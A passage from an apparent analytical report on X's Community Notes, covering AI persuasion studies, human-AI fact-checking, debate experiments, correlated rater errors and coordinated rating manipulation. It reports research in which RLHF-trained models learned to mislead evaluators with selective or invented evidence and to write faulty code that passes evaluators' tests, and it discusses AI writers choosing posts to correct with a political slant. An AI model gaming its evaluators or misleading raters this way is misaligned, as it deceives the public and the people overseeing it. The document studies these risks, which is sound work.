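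Claude's advantage was about 13 percentage points at the first question and shrank by roughly one point with each question after that. The drop came mainly on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After participants saw through one such attempt, they became less willing to follow Claude at all. Raters on X could learn to distrust an unreliable writer in the same way, but they would need to notice its errors, and they may see only a few notes from any one account.

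*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares newer models with stronger opponents, elite competitive debaters who include four world champions. AI is not always more persuasive than people, though. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation between earlier results to differences in context.

A rating panel also can't count on the truth being easier to argue for. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with AI models. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the AI as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. A later correction reversed the effect, so people who accept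 a false note may still change their minds if they see a good reply to it.

### Training that makes errors harder to catch

The models in these experiments misled people because researchers told them to be persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary training on human approval can have a similar effect.

In one study, researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long texts and to write computer programs. Some of the training rewards came from models of human judgement, and the programming reward imitated the simple tests that people tend to run. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work after the models were trained, although its correctness barely improved.

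The evaluators also became worse at catching errors. In one of the question-answering tests, they approved 41% of wrong answers before the model's training and 65% afterwards. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and made its arguments more consistent. In the programming task, it learned to write faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' tests.

Wen and colleagues' result is the clearest demonstration of the mechanism behind helpfulness hacking. X also trains its note-writing model on information about what raters approved, and R Street Institute assumes that raters spend only 1.5 minutes on each note. But Wen and colleagues used much weaker models without web search, and their rewards did not require approval from people with different viewpoints. Their result shows that this kind of training can make errors harder to catch, but it does not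 establish how often that happens on X.

### A short note compared with a conversation

A note on X is far shorter than the conversations in most persuasion experiments, and it can't respond to a reader's doubts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A 280-character note is about a quarter as long as that message.

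A note also has less room for the large amounts of information that made the AI persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI designed for maximum persuasion would make about 22 checkable claims in a conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. Few people would check that many during a chat, but a note has room for only one or two, which a careful rater can check against the source.

Some features of the short format work against accuracy. A link can make a claim look proven even if nobody opens it, and a rater can't ask the writer to explain a suspicious detail. The format also hides what the writer left out. The persuasion experiments therefore probably overstate how much a note can change someone's political opinions. The over-trust experiments are a better guide to whether a rater will accept a false note.

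### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could help people catch errors in 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected evidence and judged each sentence. It did this 50 times per sentence and chose the most common verdict, using the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

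The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences. Crowdworkers without its help were right 75.1% of the time individually, or 80.6% when the researchers took the majority view on each sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority view was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

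The researchers then gave people different parts of the AI's work on the difficult sentences. Showing only its search results and selected quotations worked best. This raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong.

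With this evidence and majority voting, the combined system reached 91.3%. Its main weakness was that no person checked the sentences the AI had judged with high confidence, which contained about three-quarters of the remaining errors, according to the published figures. A similar system on X could send uncertain notes to more raters, but it would miss false notes that the AI was sure about.

In a later round, more practised raters reached 82.7% accuracy without help. Showing them evidence on the difficult sentences no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it. Regular volunteers on X may be more like these practised raters than like newcomers.

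Later work found less to gain from combining human and AI judgements. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an improvement of only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect way of choosing between them could add at most 8.9 percentage points. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) builds on both studies and likewise says that combining judgements helps only if people and AI make different errors and there is a way to exploit the difference.

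X's raters already decide on notes themselves, so these experiments are more useful for designing the AI tools that Li and colleagues propose for them. Raters are less likely to over-trust a tool that finds the relevant passage in a source, or evidence against the note, than one that tells them whether the note is true.

### Debate as help for the judge

Another way to help people check AI work is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers hope each side will expose the other's false or weakly supported claims. They usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. The adviser has to defend the wrong answer about half the time, and the judge isn't told when.

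*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. The judges gave an answer, questioned the AI over three rounds and then answered again. GPT-4o played every AI role and could cite reference sources.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
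|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven points, but its final lead over the single adviser was significant only among the mainstream judges. The adviser's average result looks worse than an AI note writer's would, because real AI writers are presumably right much more than half the time. Each session took about 11 minutes, far longer than most people would spend on a note.

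*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit in experiments with 507 people, using a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar scientific topics. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Judges' confidence gave some indication of whether they were right, since those who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time.

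According to Carro and colleagues, debate in earlier studies tended to help when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but did not help consistently otherwise. In fact-checking, Jain and colleagues found that showing raters two opposing AI arguments in a single round neither helped nor harmed them. Si and colleagues found that opposing explanations reduced over-trust but were no better than giving people the source passages.

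Carro and colleagues also tested AI models as judges, which matters for proposals to add AI raters to Community Notes. Without any instructions about prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. Debates that help human raters may not help AI raters.

### Whether many raters cancel out each other's errors

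These experiments mainly measure individual judgements, while X combines many ratings. If people make different mistakes, a panel can be much more accurate than its members. For example, if ten raters each have a 30% chance of approving a certain kind of false note and err independently, the chance that at least six approve it is only 4.7%.

If all ten raters on a panel rely on the same polished but misleading source, they are likely to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, all ten approve the note 30% of the time and all ten reject it 70% of the time, so a majority vote is no more accurate than a single rater.

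Real panels probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose one in five false notes has a very convincing source, and each rater has a 90% chance of approving it. For the other false notes, the chance is 15%. Each rater still approves 30% of false notes on average, but the panel performs much worse than independent raters would:

| How raters make mistakes | At least 6 of 10 approve | At least 9 of 10 approve |
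|---|---|---|
| Independently | 4.7% | 0.01% |
| Convincing sources mislead most raters | 20.1% | 14.7% |
| All together | 30% | 30% |

The last column is closer to X's rule, because a note with only ten ratings needs almost unanimous support. This stricter rule protects very well against independent mistakes but poorly against shared ones. Adding raters also does little about shared mistakes. A majority of 100 independent raters would almost never approve a false note, but in the middle row a majority would still approve about 20% of them, because the convincing notes would mislead most of the new raters too.

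*SLMJury* (2026), a study of AI judges, gives a formula for this effect. If *K* judges each make errors at rate *ε*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then the variance of the panel's error rate is:

> *ε* × (1 − *ε*) × [1 + (*K* − 1) × *ρ*] / *K*

Independent errors have a correlation of zero, so the variance keeps falling as the panel grows. In the middle row of the table, the correlation is 0.43. At that correlation, ten raters reduce the variance only about as much as two independent raters would, and even an unlimited number would reduce it less than three independent raters would.

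Experiments suggest that people often make the same mistakes. Jain and colleagues had about five ratings per sentence from people who were right 75.1% of the time. If those people had made their mistakes independently, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The actual majority was right 80.6% of the time, little more than a third of the improvement expected from independent mistakes, probably because some sentences were hard for everyone.

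Voting improved accuracy even less in the debate experiments. Carro and colleagues found that after a debate, the majority vote of a small group was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 61.3% for individual judges. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the groups' accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before they answered a second time made no difference.

Replacing people with AI raters could increase the overlap in errors. On one test, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among copies of a small Qwen model and 0.66 to 0.71 among copies of stronger MiniMax models. Panels that mixed different families of models also did worse than independent judges would have. R Street's proposal to train AI raters on people with different political views would help only if those raters also made different factual mistakes.

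Results from Rahman and colleagues suggest that requiring agreement across viewpoints may not prevent shared errors when everyone hears the same misleading argument. When judges started with the right answer and an adviser then argued for the wrong one, 61% of mainstream judges and 39% of sceptics ended up with the wrong answer.

Hearing an opposing argument gave judges some protection against being misled. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates. Raters on X can get a similar benefit if another contributor writes a note explaining why a post needs no correction. For now, that contributor has to be human, because AI writers can't submit such notes.

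## Manipulation of the ratings

Honest raters can share a mistake, but some people also have reasons to get a correct note hidden or a false one shown. Raters can suppress correct notes by marking them down, or get false ones shown by working together to approve them. Writers can tailor notes to the scoring rule so that the notes win approval without being correct.

Suppression is probably the easiest of these. A note needs support from both sides to appear, so a group can block one more easily than it can get one shown. In Laprevotte's tests of the current system, one established account suppressed 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts working together got 4.0% of theirs approved.

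### A simulation with honest and hostile raters

Truong and colleagues measured how well the algorithm handles ordinary bias and deliberate suppression. They created 20,000 simulated notes and 10,750 simulated raters, and gave each note a true level of helpfulness and a viewpoint. They generated 1.84 million ratings, spread across notes and raters much as on X, and ran X's open-source code on them. Because they had set the true values, they could count the algorithm's mistakes.

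They used four error rates. Suppose 250 of 1,000 notes deserve to be shown, and the algorithm shows 150 of those along with 75 that don't deserve it:

| Error rate | What it measures | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Share of helpful notes that are withheld | 100 of 250 (40%) |
| Pollution | Share of shown notes that are unhelpful | 75 of 225 (33%) |
| Infiltration | Share of unhelpful notes that are shown | 75 of 750 (10%) |
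| Waste | Share of withheld notes that are helpful | 100 of 775 (13%) |

Infiltration and waste look low here mainly because most notes are unhelpful and the algorithm withholds most notes. Suppression and pollution matter more to readers, because suppression measures how many good corrections the public misses, and pollution measures how many of the notes it sees should have been withheld.

The simulation showed the same contrast. With honest raters, infiltration and waste rarely exceeded 20%, but more than 40% of helpful notes went unpublished under realistic conditions. This suppression rate passed 80% when some raters were much more lenient than others, and pollution reached almost 80% when the notes were highly polarised. In the most favourable baseline, with no polarisation and no tendency to rate notes from one's own side, suppression and pollution were both between 30% and 40%.

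Sparse ratings probably cause much of this error. In a smaller test where all 2,000 raters judged all 2,000 notes, suppression fell to 1.3% and pollution to 7.0%, although the notes also varied less. Many of the baseline errors were mild. The notes the algorithm showed were on average only about 1% less helpful than those that should have been shown.

The researchers then added hostile raters who marked down notes they could see were helpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the system withheld every helpful note, and the few notes it still showed were all unhelpful. X's filter for raters who often disagree with the panel's verdicts caught most of the hostile raters while they were rare. Above about 12%, their ratings changed the verdicts, so the filter no longer distinguished them from other raters.

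Hostile raters who targeted only notes with a particular viewpoint had to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress all of those notes. The algorithm went from showing about 20% of the targeted notes to showing 1%, while other notes were largely unaffected. Polarisation and a tendency to rate mostly one side's notes made the system easier to manipulate. In the worst combination of these conditions, 5% of raters were enough to suppress 90% of the helpful notes they targeted.

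These thresholds come from simulated raters and are not forecasts for X. The hostile raters recognised helpful notes perfectly, and the simulation tested only the core algorithm, without X's other defences. A note counted as helpful if it had a high true score on X's own scale, so the pollution rate doesn't measure how many notes would be false.

The number of people these percentages represent also depends on the target. If about 605,000 people contribute to Community Notes in a month, 12% of them would be roughly 73,000, so a deliberate breakdown of the whole system is unlikely. A group that only wants to protect a few politicians needs far fewer people, because a note's score depends mainly on those who rate it.

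### The influence of very active raters

A few people already have a large influence on which Community Notes appear. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings from 2021 to 2025 and found that 20% of raters had supplied about 80% of them. On posts by accounts with a known party leaning, the most active tenth of raters were also the most partisan.

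The researchers reran X's code without the ratings from the ten most active raters. Of the 152,565 notes originally shown, 4,587 (3%) were no longer shown, and 7,768 rejected notes were no longer rejected. Removing the 10,000 most active raters, about 0.8% of the total, changed far more verdicts.

This shows how much the outcome depends on a small group. If some of them left or began rating in bad faith, the effect could be large. The result does not show that those ten people abused the system. The algorithm penalises notes with few ratings, so removing any very active rater can make a good note fail. The test also reopened old notes whose status X would normally have locked two weeks after they were written.

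### The 2024 UK election

Indicator found what may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. During the 2024 UK election, five accounts tried to remove corrections from 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservative Party accounts and candidates. They marked down 97% of the corrective notes on those posts and wrote their own notes, sometimes with identical wording, saying that no correction was needed. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election.

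The notes on those posts lost their public status more often than usual. The repeated wording and timing are good evidence that the accounts were coordinated, but Indicator could not establish who ran them. Neither the Conservative Party nor X answered its questions before publication.

It is harder to tell whether the five accounts caused the notes to disappear. Other Conservative supporters probably saw the same posts and may have marked the notes down independently. Some notes may also have deserved to lose their status, since Indicator acknowledged that the group's arguments were not always wrong. The group also did not succeed every time.

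Researchers could test the effect by rerunning X's code without the five accounts' ratings, as Nudo and colleagues did for very active raters. If most of the lost notes stayed public in the rerun, that would be strong evidence that the accounts had caused their removal. If most still disappeared, ordinary opposition would be a better explanation.

Other cases show how similar coordinated manipulation and sincere disagreement can look. In 2024, Indicator relayed a report from the fact-checking company Logically Facts about a misleading post accusing the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi of calling all Hindus violent. Nine days later the post still had no visible correction, because some raters claimed that it didn't need one. In the Los Angeles mayoral race, DiResta found that 51 accurate notes had failed, which she attributed to partisan deadlock rather than an organised campaign. Readers see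 no correction in either case, but X can discount ratings from a coordinated group, whereas discounting sincere disagreement would undermine the principle behind the bridging algorithm.

### Whether shown notes keep their status

Notes that X has shown publicly often disappear even without a known campaign to manipulate their ratings. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* followed 43,782 notes that X showed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and 13,202 (30.2%) lost their public status as later ratings arrived. Notes on posts by left-leaning authors and by accounts with many followers were more likely to disappear.

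The researchers compared the number of ratings in the four hours before and after each note went public. The number rose by 39% overall, by 90% for notes that later disappeared, and by 17% for notes that stayed public.

Most of the new ratings were favourable, even for notes that later disappeared. But people whose past ratings resembled the note writer's became more supportive, while those with opposing records became more negative. The second group supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in this period, but rerunning the algorithm without its later ratings raised scores the most for the notes that had disappeared.

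The paper concludes that notes disappear more because of partisan or strategic rating than because of poor quality. The evidence for this is mixed. Opponents marked down notes with high-quality sources, which suggests that source quality was not their main concern. But removing a note's critics will usually raise its score, whether or not they are right. A note can also become public because people from one side happened to rate it first, and it should then lose its status if the other side has good objections. The researchers did not check whether the notes that disappeared were accurate.

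According to the paper, its data also can't separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordination. The 30.2% figure is therefore most useful as a rough baseline. In a case like the UK election, investigators need to show that notes disappeared more often than similar political notes normally do.

X now holds qualifying notes for a short time before showing them. This should prevent some of the quickest reversals, but it also delays corrections that would have lasted.

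### Getting bad notes approved

Suppressing notes may be easier, but a group that gets a false note approved is the more serious threat to AI oversight. Baxter and colleagues said X needed something better than counting votes partly because its data and code are public, so anyone can study how the system reaches its decisions. The bridging algorithm prevents one side from winning just by having more raters.

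The algorithm does not rule out manipulation by people who coordinate across the viewpoints it measures. In *Gaming Consensus*, a 2026 study for the machine-learning conference ICML, researchers including X staff found that coordinated raters could lift some weaker notes over the threshold. X has since deployed mitigations.

Governments and armed groups may have the motive and the people to manipulate ratings. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, examined whether Meta should take its programme beyond the United States. The board supported such programmes only if they had enough scale, speed and protection against manipulation. It advised Meta to leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks at first, and not to introduce notes during a crisis or prolonged conflict. The board warned that poor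 internet access or danger may also keep some groups in such places from contributing. The remaining raters could then be unrepresentative even if none of them cheated.

### Defences and their costs

X looks for unusual patterns that suggest contributors are working together. According to Social Media Today, an update extended this to coordination between a note's writer and its raters, and X now counts coordinated ratings as if they came from one person. The outlet describes this as a defence against coordinated efforts to approve notes or mark them down. But the X statement it quotes covers only ratings that help a note become public, so it is less clear how well the update protects against coordinated efforts to mark notes down.

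Any such detector can also penalise honest people, because strangers with similar views may follow the same accounts and rate the same notes alike. When X's filter was used against coordinated suppression in the simulation by Truong and colleagues, most of the raters it removed were honest. Losing honest raters would be especially harmful on subjects with few informed raters.

Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose past ratings, after adjusting for ideology, better match the estimated quality of notes. They tested this on 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, adding simulated campaigns by groups trying to suppress notes. Their method reduced the campaigns' effect on the scores of targeted notes by 8% to 39%, depending on the size of the groups. It also needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach a stable estimate of a note's quality.

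However, like X's existing filter, the method has no independent source of truth to check ratings against, so it is better at stopping a small dishonest group than at correcting a mistake that raters share.

Making suppression harder can make it easier to promote bad notes. Under Laprevotte's alternative rule, a single account could suppress only 5.6% of the notes it targeted, but five accounts working together could get more than four times as many of their chosen notes approved as under the existing rule. X would have to decide how many good notes it is willing to lose to keep out one false note.

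Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in the share of notes with a particular viewpoint that become public. This could reveal a campaign even if each hostile rating looked normal. But it requires a reliable way to classify the notes by viewpoint, and manipulation makes the algorithm's own estimates less accurate. Independent researchers could classify the notes instead, as they already do for some political posts.

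### What AI writers change

AI note writers can't rate notes, so they can't directly help suppress or promote them. They also can't submit notes saying that a post needs no correction, as the accounts in the UK case did. An AI writer has to keep winning approval, because X cuts its daily allowance of notes if its record gets worse. An operator who openly floods the system with propaganda will soon be able to submit very little.

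The limits are weaker against an operator who submits accurate notes but chooses posts unfairly. Suppose two political sides each make 1,000 false claims, and an AI writer submits notes on 800 from one side and 200 from the other. If 10% of the notes on each side are shown, the public sees 80 corrections of one side and 20 of the other. Raters judge each note separately, so they can't see the imbalance. A few operators write most AI notes, so a slant in one operator's choices does more harm than the same slant in one volunteer's.

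A writer that corrects one political side more often is not necessarily biased, since that side may make more false claims. Nudo and colleagues cite earlier research that found that notes flagged Republican posts more often than Democratic ones, and that neither rater bias nor the mix of users fully explained the difference. A fair test would start with comparable false claims from both sides and check which ones the AI writer left uncorrected.

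Helpfulness hacking can also be deliberate. It would look much like ordinary optimisation to an outsider, and if raters don't catch the errors, a dishonest operator can have the same effect as a careless one.

AI writers may also make suppression easier indirectly. If they double the number of notes and the number of volunteers stays the same, each note gets half as many ratings on average. Five hostile accounts that would supply 10% of the ratings on a note with 50 would supply 20% if it had only 25. Truong and colleagues also warn that using language models to help write notes might make the system more vulnerable to coordinated raters.

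No case of deliberate abuse by an AI note writer appears to have been documented. The false "No Kings" note spread widely, but nothing in the Columbia Journalism Review's account suggests that the operator meant to deceive. The lack of documented cases is only weak reassurance, because AI writers have been active for just 15 months. Indicator's analysis of the UK accounts appeared more than a year after the election, and accounts that mark down 97% of corrections are easier to spot than an AI writer that skips certain posts.

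The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2025) told the Oversight Board that X had not updated its published account of the programme's challenges since introducing AI contributors. X's researchers have since published work on manipulation by raters, but bias in which claims AI writers correct needs different safeguards.

### Checks that raters are distinct people

The rule that only humans rate notes depends on X knowing who its raters are. An X executive told Canadian parliamentarians that contributors need a verified phone number and an account that is in good standing and at least six months old, according to openparliament.ca. X then admits applicants at random each week.

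During the pilot, Twitter's *Signing up* guide also required a phone number from a trusted US carrier that no other contributor account was using. According to the guide, these rules made it more likely that contributors were real people rather than bots or hostile actors. Meta has similar rules on account age and good standing, but contributors can set up two-factor authentication instead of verifying a phone number. Two-factor authentication protects an account from theft, but it is weaker evidence that each account belongs to a different person.

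These checks make it slower and more expensive to create many accounts, particularly after a crisis or election campaign has begun. But a phone number doesn't prove that its owner reads the notes. A person could let a language model choose the ratings, and the public data wouldn't show it. If many raters did this, the panel could gradually become a group of AI judges with similar weaknesses, even if nobody intended to manipulate the ratings.

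X could require stronger proof of identity, but this might discourage volunteers who fear retaliation. Meta keeps contributors anonymous so that they feel comfortable writing notes and people judge the notes by their content. A platform could verify identities without making them public, although contributors would have to trust it with sensitive information.

Even perfect identity checks would not stop real people from working together. If the five accounts in the UK case belonged to five different people, all five could have passed the checks.
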